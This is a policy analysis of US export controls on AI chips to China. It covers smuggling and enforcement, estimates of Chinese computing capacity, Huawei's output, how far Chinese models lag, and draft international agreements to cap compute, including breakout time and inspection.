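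The November rule's presumption of knowledge should make ignorance a weaker defence, and the export regulations already defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, according to National Law Review. But BIS could hardly deny Nvidia all export privileges without hurting much of the American AI industry. The threat of denial is far more believable against a small server distributor.

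BIS has less legal reach over a foreign data-centre operator, so it relies mainly on the threat to withhold future chips. The threat works only if every seller complies and the ban covers the operator's subsidiaries.

BIS can't fine a foreign government that tolerates evasion, but it can require licences for the whole country, as it did in November for five countries. This also delays chips for honest companies, which then have a reason to press their government for better enforcement or to look for another supplier. The measure therefore works best on governments that could stop the smuggling and want American chips more than the business that smuggling brings.

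Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips. It says it never issued one to Speedmatrix, and it is now checking whether the company's chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Singapore does not ban transfers of advanced AI chips to foreign companies, but its police joined BIS in checking Megaspeed. Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of arranging exports of 130 Nvidia servers, 74 of which reached China.

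### Are leaky controls worth having?

Critics argue that controls this easy to evade cost American companies sales without denying China much. Quartz said a thriving black market had made the debate over export rules "largely academic", citing a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 banned H100s. If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers have brought in more computing power than Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips also aren't subject to the conditions BIS attaches to licensed ones.

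The order that Quartz cites also suggests that smuggling makes chips more expensive. It works out to $50,000 per chip, including the servers, and Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, a Chinese developer with a fixed budget would get only half to two-thirds as many chips as it could have bought legally.

Smuggling also seems to supply far fewer chips than Chinese companies want. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, less than a tenth of the 3.4 million in the American licence applications. Even if those applications overstated demand several times over, smugglers were meeting only part of the actual demand.

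The argument that smuggling can't reach a large scale has weakened. In 2024 one Chinese vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and a developer would have needed hundreds of such deals to build a frontier cluster. The Super Micro case allegedly involved about 80,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, one well-organised route can supply a large training cluster.

After a classified briefing, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said export controls had strengthened the American lead despite smuggling. The public can't check the evidence behind that claim, and both men already supported tighter controls.

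Enforcement has been poor, as critics say, but that is a better reason to improve it than to drop the controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group contrasts robust enforcement with a transactional approach to China, and expects something in between. Robust enforcement wouldn't have to cost much. Doubling BIS's budget would cost about $235 million a year, the price of 4,700 smuggled H100s at $50,000 each.

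## What allocation changes do to computing capacity and AI progress

A government that cuts off a rival's access to chips usually wants to slow the rival's AI development. Whether it succeeds depends on how much computing capacity the rival loses and how well the rival's developers manage with what remains. Estimating the lost capacity is mostly arithmetic, although the inputs are uncertain.

### The capacity equation

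Developers can use chips in their own country and rent others abroad, so:

usable capacity next year = this year's stock − retirements + domestic chips + imports + newly rented capacity

Retiring old chips matters little while computing capacity is growing fast. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of it.

A hypothetical country can use 1 million H100-equivalents and retires none. Over the next year, it expects to add 500,000 from its own factories, 400,000 from imports and 300,000 by renting abroad, for a total of 2.2 million, a 120% increase. If another government blocks the imports and new rentals, the country ends the year with 1.5 million, a 50% increase. Adding only 500,000 a year from its own factories, it would reach 2.2 million 2.4 years from the start, 1.4 years later than expected.

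The delay depends a lot on what else happens.

| Case | Capacity after one year | Delay in reaching the old target |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 2.2 million | none |
| Imports and new rentals stop | 1.5 million | 1.4 years |
| Same, but the country stockpiled 200,000 chips first | 1.7 million | 1.0 years |
| Same, but domestic output rises to 600,000 a year | 1.6 million | 1.0 years |
| Same, and it loses 200,000 chips that it already rented | 1.3 million | 1.8 years |

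Higher domestic output helps every year, unlike a stockpile, which helps only once. If domestic output starts at 500,000 and grows by 50% a year, the delay shrinks to about 11 months.

A shortage of electricity makes a cut less effective. Suppose the country has power for only 600,000 of the 900,000 chips it planned to install at home. The other 300,000 imported chips would have sat idle even without the cut, so the country would have reached 1.9 million usable H100-equivalents, not 2.2 million. The cut therefore reduces its total by 400,000 H100-equivalents instead of 700,000, and sets it back 0.8 years instead of 1.4.

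### China's capacity in 2026

Estimates of China's total AI computing capacity differ by about a factor of two, but two calculations in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) nearly agree. One author added up chip supplies and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads needed and got 2.8 million. They hadn't shared their numbers beforehand, but they warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

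According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, IFP's October forecast is much higher, at 4.6 million for 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. In November, ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity at roughly 1.2 million, or a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million. Growth since April explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

An industry estimate seems lower. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur project that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" in 2026, up 88% in a year, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, that is the capacity of about 2.6 million H100s. It presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and perhaps smuggled ones.

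IFP's forecast is the most useful for the capacity equation because press reports give several of its parts. Chinese factories will have supplied about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and will add 1.3 million in 2027, according to SANA's *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية*. Rented capacity was expected to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. Legal imports and smuggling would account for the remaining 1.1 million or so of growth in 2027, net of retired chips.

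IFP made this forecast before the November 2026 rule on renting. Removing parts of the forecast gives a rough idea of how much could be gained or lost in 2027.

| What happens in 2027 | China's H100-equivalents at the end of the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's forecast | 8.8 million | 91% |
| No additional rentals | 7.0 million | 52% |
| All foreign rentals end | 6.0 million | 30% |
| Net imports and smuggling also fall to zero | 4.9 million | 7% |

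The last case is extreme, because smuggling won't stop completely and some imports are legal. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards fall just within American export limits and are mostly useful for simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model starts its answer.

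The world's stock is growing by a factor of at least 2.5 a year, so China's share would fall in every row.

Researchers agree more closely about how much capacity is rented. By IFP's numbers, rented chips make up about 22% of Chinese capacity in 2026, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, says roughly 30%. These overall shares understate the importance of renting for new models, because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third among clusters that could train the most advanced models.

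### Huawei's output and its memory problem

Huawei's production is the largest part of China's domestic supply and one of the hardest to estimate. Tom's Hardware forecasts 1.6 million Huawei AI chips in 2026. A 2025 Bloomberg report, described in MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, gave the same number for dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, including dies already in stock. Huawei planned to use two dies in each of about 600,000 chips, so 1.6 million dies would make at most a million chips. If each chip is equivalent to half to three-quarters of an H100, Huawei's output is between 500,000 H100-equivalents, using the lower chip count, and 1.2 million, using the higher one.

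Even high estimates of Chinese output are small compared with American supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, deliberately assumed high Huawei production of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still got only 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's output. According to the Hudson Institute, IFP had estimated 1 to 2% of American production for 2026, or the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips compared with 6.89 million.

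Sources disagree more about what holds Huawei back. Epoch AI calls high-bandwidth memory the key bottleneck. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript that draws on IFP's work. If those other sources ran out, Chinese memory makers would have to supply Huawei with more than six times as much to maintain its output. SemiAnalysis supports Epoch AI's view. It calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month to make millions of dies, about a third of what it conservatively expects SMIC to produce in 2026.

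Other analysts emphasize limited factory capacity. An analyst at Maybank quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Both groups could be right, since SMIC's factories can be full while Huawei lacks memory for the dies it receives. But memory is probably the more urgent problem, because a stockpile of memory can run out.

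Huawei is designing chips faster than it promised. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of its Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early, which ServerNews says will be in the first quarter of 2027. Peddie also reports that Huawei admits it can't meet demand. Releasing the chip earlier will help the company only if it can make enough of them.

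### What H200 sales would have changed

When the United States decided to allow H200 sales, several American think tanks forecast a large effect. IFP calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, and that Chinese developers could use it to build supercomputers about as fast as the best American ones at roughly 50% higher cost. It assumed that Huawei would not match the H200 before the end of 2027, but Huawei's new schedule makes that less certain. TIME reported that CNAS expected the policy to let China import more than twice as many chips as Chinese manufacturers would make in 2026.

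Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip under export control with the best one outside it, and found that the new policy could shrink the performance gap from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. China could therefore buy much better chips, but this per-chip comparison doesn't show how much total capacity would change.

The number of chips matters more for the overall lead. IFP puts the American advantage in compute at about 16 to 1. (Epoch AI's shares by location imply only 7 to 1, because they leave American-owned chips in other countries out of the American share and count all chips in China, regardless of owner.) If all 880,000 chips that the United States had approved by May reached China, IFP's ratio would fall to about 13 to 1. If all 3.4 million that companies requested reached China, it would fall to about 9 to 1. These calculations count each chip as one H100 and leave the American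 total unchanged.

In practice the sales have hardly changed the ratio. The mainland may have received about 50,000 H200s, or 1% of IFP's estimate of Chinese capacity. The forecasts assumed that Beijing would allow the imports, and they may still have been right about the chips themselves.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the gap in compute might suggest. Epoch AI combined many benchmark results and found an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. IFP estimates six and a half months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested the gap could grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, although a recent change in the index's method had put Chinese models slightly further behind.

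In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 to 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. On the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford University's much-quoted figure for this lead, 2.7% (The Next Web, 2026), means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. Many people asking everyday questions can't tell which model is more capable, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult work.

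IFP estimated that China should be about 13 months behind on compute alone. A simple model gives the same answer. If each year developers use four times as much compute to train their best models, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year. Closing a 16-fold gap then takes 13 months.

The podcast attributes the rest to distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of the gap, as much as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips would. In the simple model, four times as many chips would shorten China's lag by 6.7 months, to about the actual lag of Chinese models.

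But the match doesn't prove that distillation is the cause. Chinese researchers may be better at using scarce chips, and it is easier to follow a leader who has shown what works. Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficiency, adoption and robotics, partly because they lack compute. A benchmark of the most capable models could miss such progress.

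Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The range is plausible, because in the simple model China would be about 18 months behind if it had only its own chips and no distillation. However, Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, and no government can take back all the foreign chips already in China.

### Training on Huawei's chips

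China's own chips can replace Nvidia's only if developers can train frontier models on them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

A slow link or software fault in one place can hold up every chip in a training run, whereas a data centre that only runs models can restart a failed machine, losing only a few requests.

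The evidence has improved since then, though much of it comes from interested parties. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips and software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had been used for post-training a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training, which adjusts an existing model, usually takes far less computing power than the initial training, and 1,000 chips is a small cluster.

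DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. This would be the first real test of whether Chinese chips can train frontier models at scale. The article's unnamed sources say success would show that they can, but don't say how far the training has got.

DeepSeek may also have too few chips. According to The Standard, Chinese media calculated that a model with two trillion parameters needs 30,000 H100s, or about as many of Huawei's newer chips. DeepSeek had reportedly received 16,000. The calculation doesn't specify a training time, so DeepSeek could still train the model by taking longer, but a developer that needs twice as long for each model can test fewer ideas.

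### The first weeks of the rental rule

Chinese companies were short of compute well before the United States restricted renting it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and limited usage again in October. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of capacity had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

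Since November, companies have reported more trouble:

- Tencent expects the next versions of its model to take longer to train.
- Alibaba may reduce its long-term target for new data centres.
- Zhipu has reportedly postponed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips.
- Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.
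- At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

In mid-November, DeepSeek also began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, so that it could use more chips for training. The timing is consistent with the rule being the cause, but DeepSeek relied less than its rivals on foreign data centres, so V5 may be the better explanation.

Companies that build products on existing models have noticed little effect from US chip restrictions. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes the founder of an education company as saying that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need the best chips.

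These are mostly expectations and postponed plans. Existing tenants' data centres don't need licences until February. Models released in late November finished training before the rule existed, so the rule can't explain the larger gap in benchmark scores that month.

ChinaTalk has published the most detailed forecast. It estimates how much later China will reach a given amount of installed compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. The article's headline gives a six-month delay, which suggests that in its central case the rule stops somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

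About half of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's results comes from how much the rule actually stops. The exemption for recommender systems could be important. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. If BIS accepts that much of this capacity is used only to rank videos, the rule will stop far less.

The foundry restrictions could matter too, but ChinaTalk's model leaves them out. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese companies' total chip supply for 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas. The Financial Times, cited by ChinaTalk, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

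### Can researchers invent better algorithms without many chips?

Better algorithms partly make up for a shortage of chips, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. But researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. A limit on compute could therefore slow AI progress in two ways, by making models smaller and by delaying the development of more efficient algorithms.

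Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested the second effect. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training, used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. He read the original paper for each one and, where he could, estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations fell below various limits.

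The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, needed only eight chips from 2016, which together had less than a tenth of an H100's speed. ZeRO, a method of splitting a model across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but hardly any total computation, because its inventors mainly had to show that it worked on many chips at once. About a quarter of the innovations used negligible total computation.

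Barnett found that even very strict compute limits would have ruled out only about half of the catalogued innovations, whether the limit was eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have far more hardware than either limit would allow.

The study has several important limitations, most of which Barnett points out himself:

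- It counts only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers may have used much more compute on failed ideas.
- An idea that works in a small model may need expensive tests before a developer trusts it in a large one.
- It leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which work at the largest scale.
- It covers only pretraining, although developers now make a lot of progress in later stages of training.

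These omissions suggest that limits would harm research more than the study found. But researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner, so some of the excluded half might still have appeared.

The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware doubled each year. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would hurt a university or a small startup, but large Chinese companies already have many times that much computing capacity.

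The study also didn't measure how useful each innovation was, and some matter far more than others, so half of the innovations doesn't necessarily mean half of the progress. Still, the finding makes it fairly likely that an export control limits how large a model a rival can train and how many users it can serve much more than it limits what the rival's researchers can invent. A better-supplied competitor can use the same published algorithms on more chips, so new ideas alone don't let the rival catch up.

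### Slowing a rival and speeding its self-sufficiency

Supporters of export controls say the controls slow China down, while critics say the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Some evidence supports each claim.

The controls have reduced China's computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that companies there pay $2.8 million for a B300 server that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, which they wouldn't do if they could get enough chips another way. Shortages have also affected products. In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese companies that had trained excellent models.

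It is harder to show that the controls have slowed the development of Chinese models. Chinese developers have stayed roughly seven months behind on average. They might have caught up without the controls, but nobody can observe that. Rented chips, smuggling and distillation offset some of the controls' effect, so a stricter policy could have a larger one.

The main evidence for faster self-sufficiency is market share. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, and would fall to 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chipmakers' share would double to nearly 90%. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, money that helps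 pay for new designs and factories.

Those shares cover only sales inside China, so they can mislead. IFP's forecast also includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and with those counted, about 65% of the companies' compute would still have come from American designs at the end of 2027. A domestic share can also rise simply because Nvidia leaves the market. Beijing itself kept out most of the H200s, so American controls are only partly responsible for changes in these shares.

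Controls may have changed research as well. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied open-source AI projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The paper reports these as associations, and Chinese policy already favoured open-source software, so the controls may not have caused all of the change.

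Both claims can be true over different periods. Suppose that without a cut, factories in the country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents would supply 500,000 in the first year and 30% more each year after that, while imports and rentals would stay at 700,000 a year. A cut would end the imports and rentals, but guaranteed customers and government money would make domestic output grow by 60% a year.

| End of year | Capacity without the cut | Capacity with the cut |
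|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 5.1 million | 3.6 million |
| 5 | 9.0 million | 8.9 million |
| 6 | 11.6 million | 14.1 million |

For five years, the cut leaves the country with less capacity than it would otherwise have had, but in the sixth it has more. If domestic output grows by 40% instead of 60%, the country catches up only in the ninth year. If a lack of memory or machinery keeps growth at 30%, it never catches up.

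Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory matter so much to the argument because a country that can't expand its factories gets the delay without the later benefit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly expects production capacity to limit Chinese chips through 2028 and to improve considerably within about five years, according to 何. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how developers meanwhile have to choose between building better models now and preparing for further sanctions.

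A government that expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI would accept faster Chinese self-sufficiency in the 2030s in exchange for delaying China now, but one that expects a long competition should worry more about the sixth year in the table.

### American buyers, Nvidia and third countries

Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next, so American companies are likely to take many of the chips that Chinese companies can't use. But the effect on American supply is small, because China's rented pool of 1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents is only about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026, if that stock has kept growing at its recent rate.

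Nvidia's order backlog protects its revenue for now, and some of its Chinese business is moving to products the rules allow. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, at least twice as many as it can reportedly make in 2027. These cards don't use high-bandwidth memory, so they compete less directly with the chips American companies want. Nvidia faces a greater risk later, if chips become plentiful again and Chinese developers have gotten used to Huawei's software.

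Third countries have more to lose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. The risk is concentrated in Johor, Malaysia, where three sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk.

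Some Chinese demand may move elsewhere. Before the rule, Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. Chinese companies are now looking for capacity in Europe and the United States through local firms with no obvious link to China. Operators in South-East Asia have fewer options. One Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that data centres that couldn't find them might have to reduce capacity.

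## Proposals for agreed limits on computing capacity between states

Export controls and compulsory orders let one government decide alone who gets chips. States could also agree to limit computing capacity, as they have limited warships and nuclear missiles. The usual aim is to slow AI development until researchers know how to make very capable systems safe, without letting a rival get ahead. No states have signed such an agreement, but researchers have written detailed drafts.

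### A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation whose staff think that AI much smarter than people could kill everyone. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers set out the full text of an agreement to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. Its main limits apply to training:

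| Operations used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance |
| More than 10²⁴ | No country may allow it |
| More than 10²³, to modify a model that predates the agreement | No country may allow it |

The agreement's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train V3 in 2024, so the agreement would forbid training runs of a size that companies have already completed.

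Inspectors can find chips much more easily than calculations. The draft therefore requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor continuously. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models. Governments must give 14 days' notice before any chips are moved and update their registers of clusters every 90 days.

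Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because forbidden training would be impractically slow on so few. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 would perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

Countries would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters, and many would probably miss that legal deadline. The draft's own appendix sets out a longer timeline, in which authorities would locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest.

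A council made up initially of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and each country would have a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would get a vote only if the council admitted them as members.

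### A milder plan

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a later and shorter pause, called Plan A. According to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Under the plan, both countries declare their chips, and developers train models only in data centres that inspectors audit.

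Plan A gives up fewer of AI's benefits, because development continues for years before the pause. But Scher and colleagues think a late pause is much harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as what they train, and the model could help its owner find better algorithms. The choice between the plans depends largely on whether anyone can recognise the last safe level before passing it.

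### Dividing a limited total

The MIRI draft applies the same training limit to every country and doesn't give countries shares of the world's chips. However, it lets the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, and somebody would then have to decide who gets those chips.

Suppose country A has 8 million H100-equivalents, 300 million people and an economy of $30 trillion. Country B has 2 million H100-equivalents, 1.2 billion people and an economy of $20 trillion. They agree to reduce their combined capacity from 10 million to 6 million.

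| Rule for shares | A's limit | B's limit | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holdings | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | −3.2 million | −0.8 million |
| Economic size | 3.6 million | 2.4 million | −4.4 million | +0.4 million |
| Equality | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | −5.0 million | +1.0 million |
| Population | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | −6.8 million | +2.8 million |

Allocating by existing holdings is the only rule under which both countries cut. It is also the easiest for A to accept, but it rewards A for having built the most and encourages both to build more before the counting date. If B doubled its holdings to 4 million during negotiations, its share would rise from 20% to 33%.

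Equal limits would leave neither country with an obvious advantage if the agreement collapsed, but country A would have to give up its lead. Limits based on population make sense if the chips mostly serve the public, but much less sense if A fears country B's army. Limits based on economic size would probably match commercial demand best, though the result depends on the exchange rate the negotiators use.

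If the United States and China divided a combined limit on compute in proportion to their existing holdings, China would get about 6%, based on IFP's estimate that the United States has 16 times as much compute. Dividing it by population would give China about 80%. No principle is likely to settle a gap that wide, so the two countries would bargain over their shares, perhaps offering concessions on trade or security.

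### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty, an example of such bargaining, limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000.

The negotiators started from existing strength but disagreed about how to measure it. Japan wanted 70% of the American total. The United States offered 60%, which counted ships it was still building. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted that figure in return for an American and British promise not to strengthen their fortifications at several Pacific bases. Negotiators setting limits on chips would face a similar dispute over whether to count chips on order and half-built data centres.

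Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it made navies scrap dozens of capital ships, which shows that states will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. The treaty stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade, but it did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It allowed each cruiser to weigh up to 10,000 tons, so navies competed to build cruisers of that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to these ships, but France and Italy did not accept its main restrictions.

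The Washington treaty also had no inspectors, and Japan built some cruisers well above the permitted weight. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

A limit on compute could similarly lead states to compete through whatever it doesn't restrict, such as better algorithms, or chips with more memory but the same peak speed.

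### Breakout time

Japan took four years to finish the *Yamato*, which gave other navies time to respond. Breakout time is the time a state would need to rebuild forbidden capacity after leaving an agreement. For computing capacity, roughly:

breakout time = (capacity needed − capacity kept) ÷ capacity added per month

If a forbidden project needs 1 million H100-equivalents, a state that has kept 200,000 and can make 20,000 a month has a breakout time of 40 months. If its factories can make 100,000 a month, the breakout time is eight months. This is why the MIRI draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips.

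A state that still has all its chips could break out of an agreement almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that breakout might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their chips and factories, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Under their draft, a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving and must hand over or disable its large clusters. A government that leaves to build superintelligence seems unlikely to comply. The draft's last resort is force, including military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips.

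Breakout time, which is how long a country would need to catch up in secret with a rival that had paused, can shrink even if everyone complies. In Gan's economic model, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the same country would need only 5.7 months. In this example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs would extend that to 32 months, still far short of Plan A's five years. The 19- and 32-month figures are illustrative because Gan assumed the values behind them. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it suggests that a long pause in training also needs a limit on chip production.

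### Tightening a limit in steps

States can begin with limits they can check. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect, and that a 1974 treaty then capped their size. An agreement on chips could first require countries to declare clusters of more than 10,000 chips, then cap new chip production, then limit training, and finally extend the declarations to small clusters. Each step would begin once inspectors had confirmed compliance with the previous one.

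The training limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep getting about three times as efficient each year, the council would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²³ after two to hold capability steady. Under the MIRI draft, either government could block each cut. A schedule of cuts that continued unless both governments objected would be harder to stall, though governments might be less willing to sign it.

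### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that inspectors could find every chip. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and power use, but that clusters with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A summary of Plan A, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. An untracked 1.5% of today's world stock would be roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. These chips would be much less dangerous scattered among thousands of owners than hidden by one government.

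Ansari found that the hardware checks a treaty most needs are also the least developed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for them, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. These inspections would probably catch a company breaking the rules, but would do little about a secret military laboratory. Companies would also fear that the inspectors were stealing their methods.

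Better algorithms are a harder problem. At a threefold improvement each year, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match today's forbidden 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Barnett's study of past innovations also suggests that many new algorithms need few chips. A fixed limit on compute alone would work for only a few years, so the MIRI draft also bans some AI research. The ban depends on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the skills to do that research. Governments would have to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could misuse such methods.

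A halt would also delay the medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth that better AI might bring. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, so a pause would do them little harm. That argument is reasonable for a pause of a few years, but not for one that lasts decades.

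The agreement would give two governments control over the world's most advanced computing, with power to inspect and punish countries that have no vote. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might then control a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept that comparison. Admitting more countries to the council would spread the power, but each new member would add another veto.

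### Where governments stand

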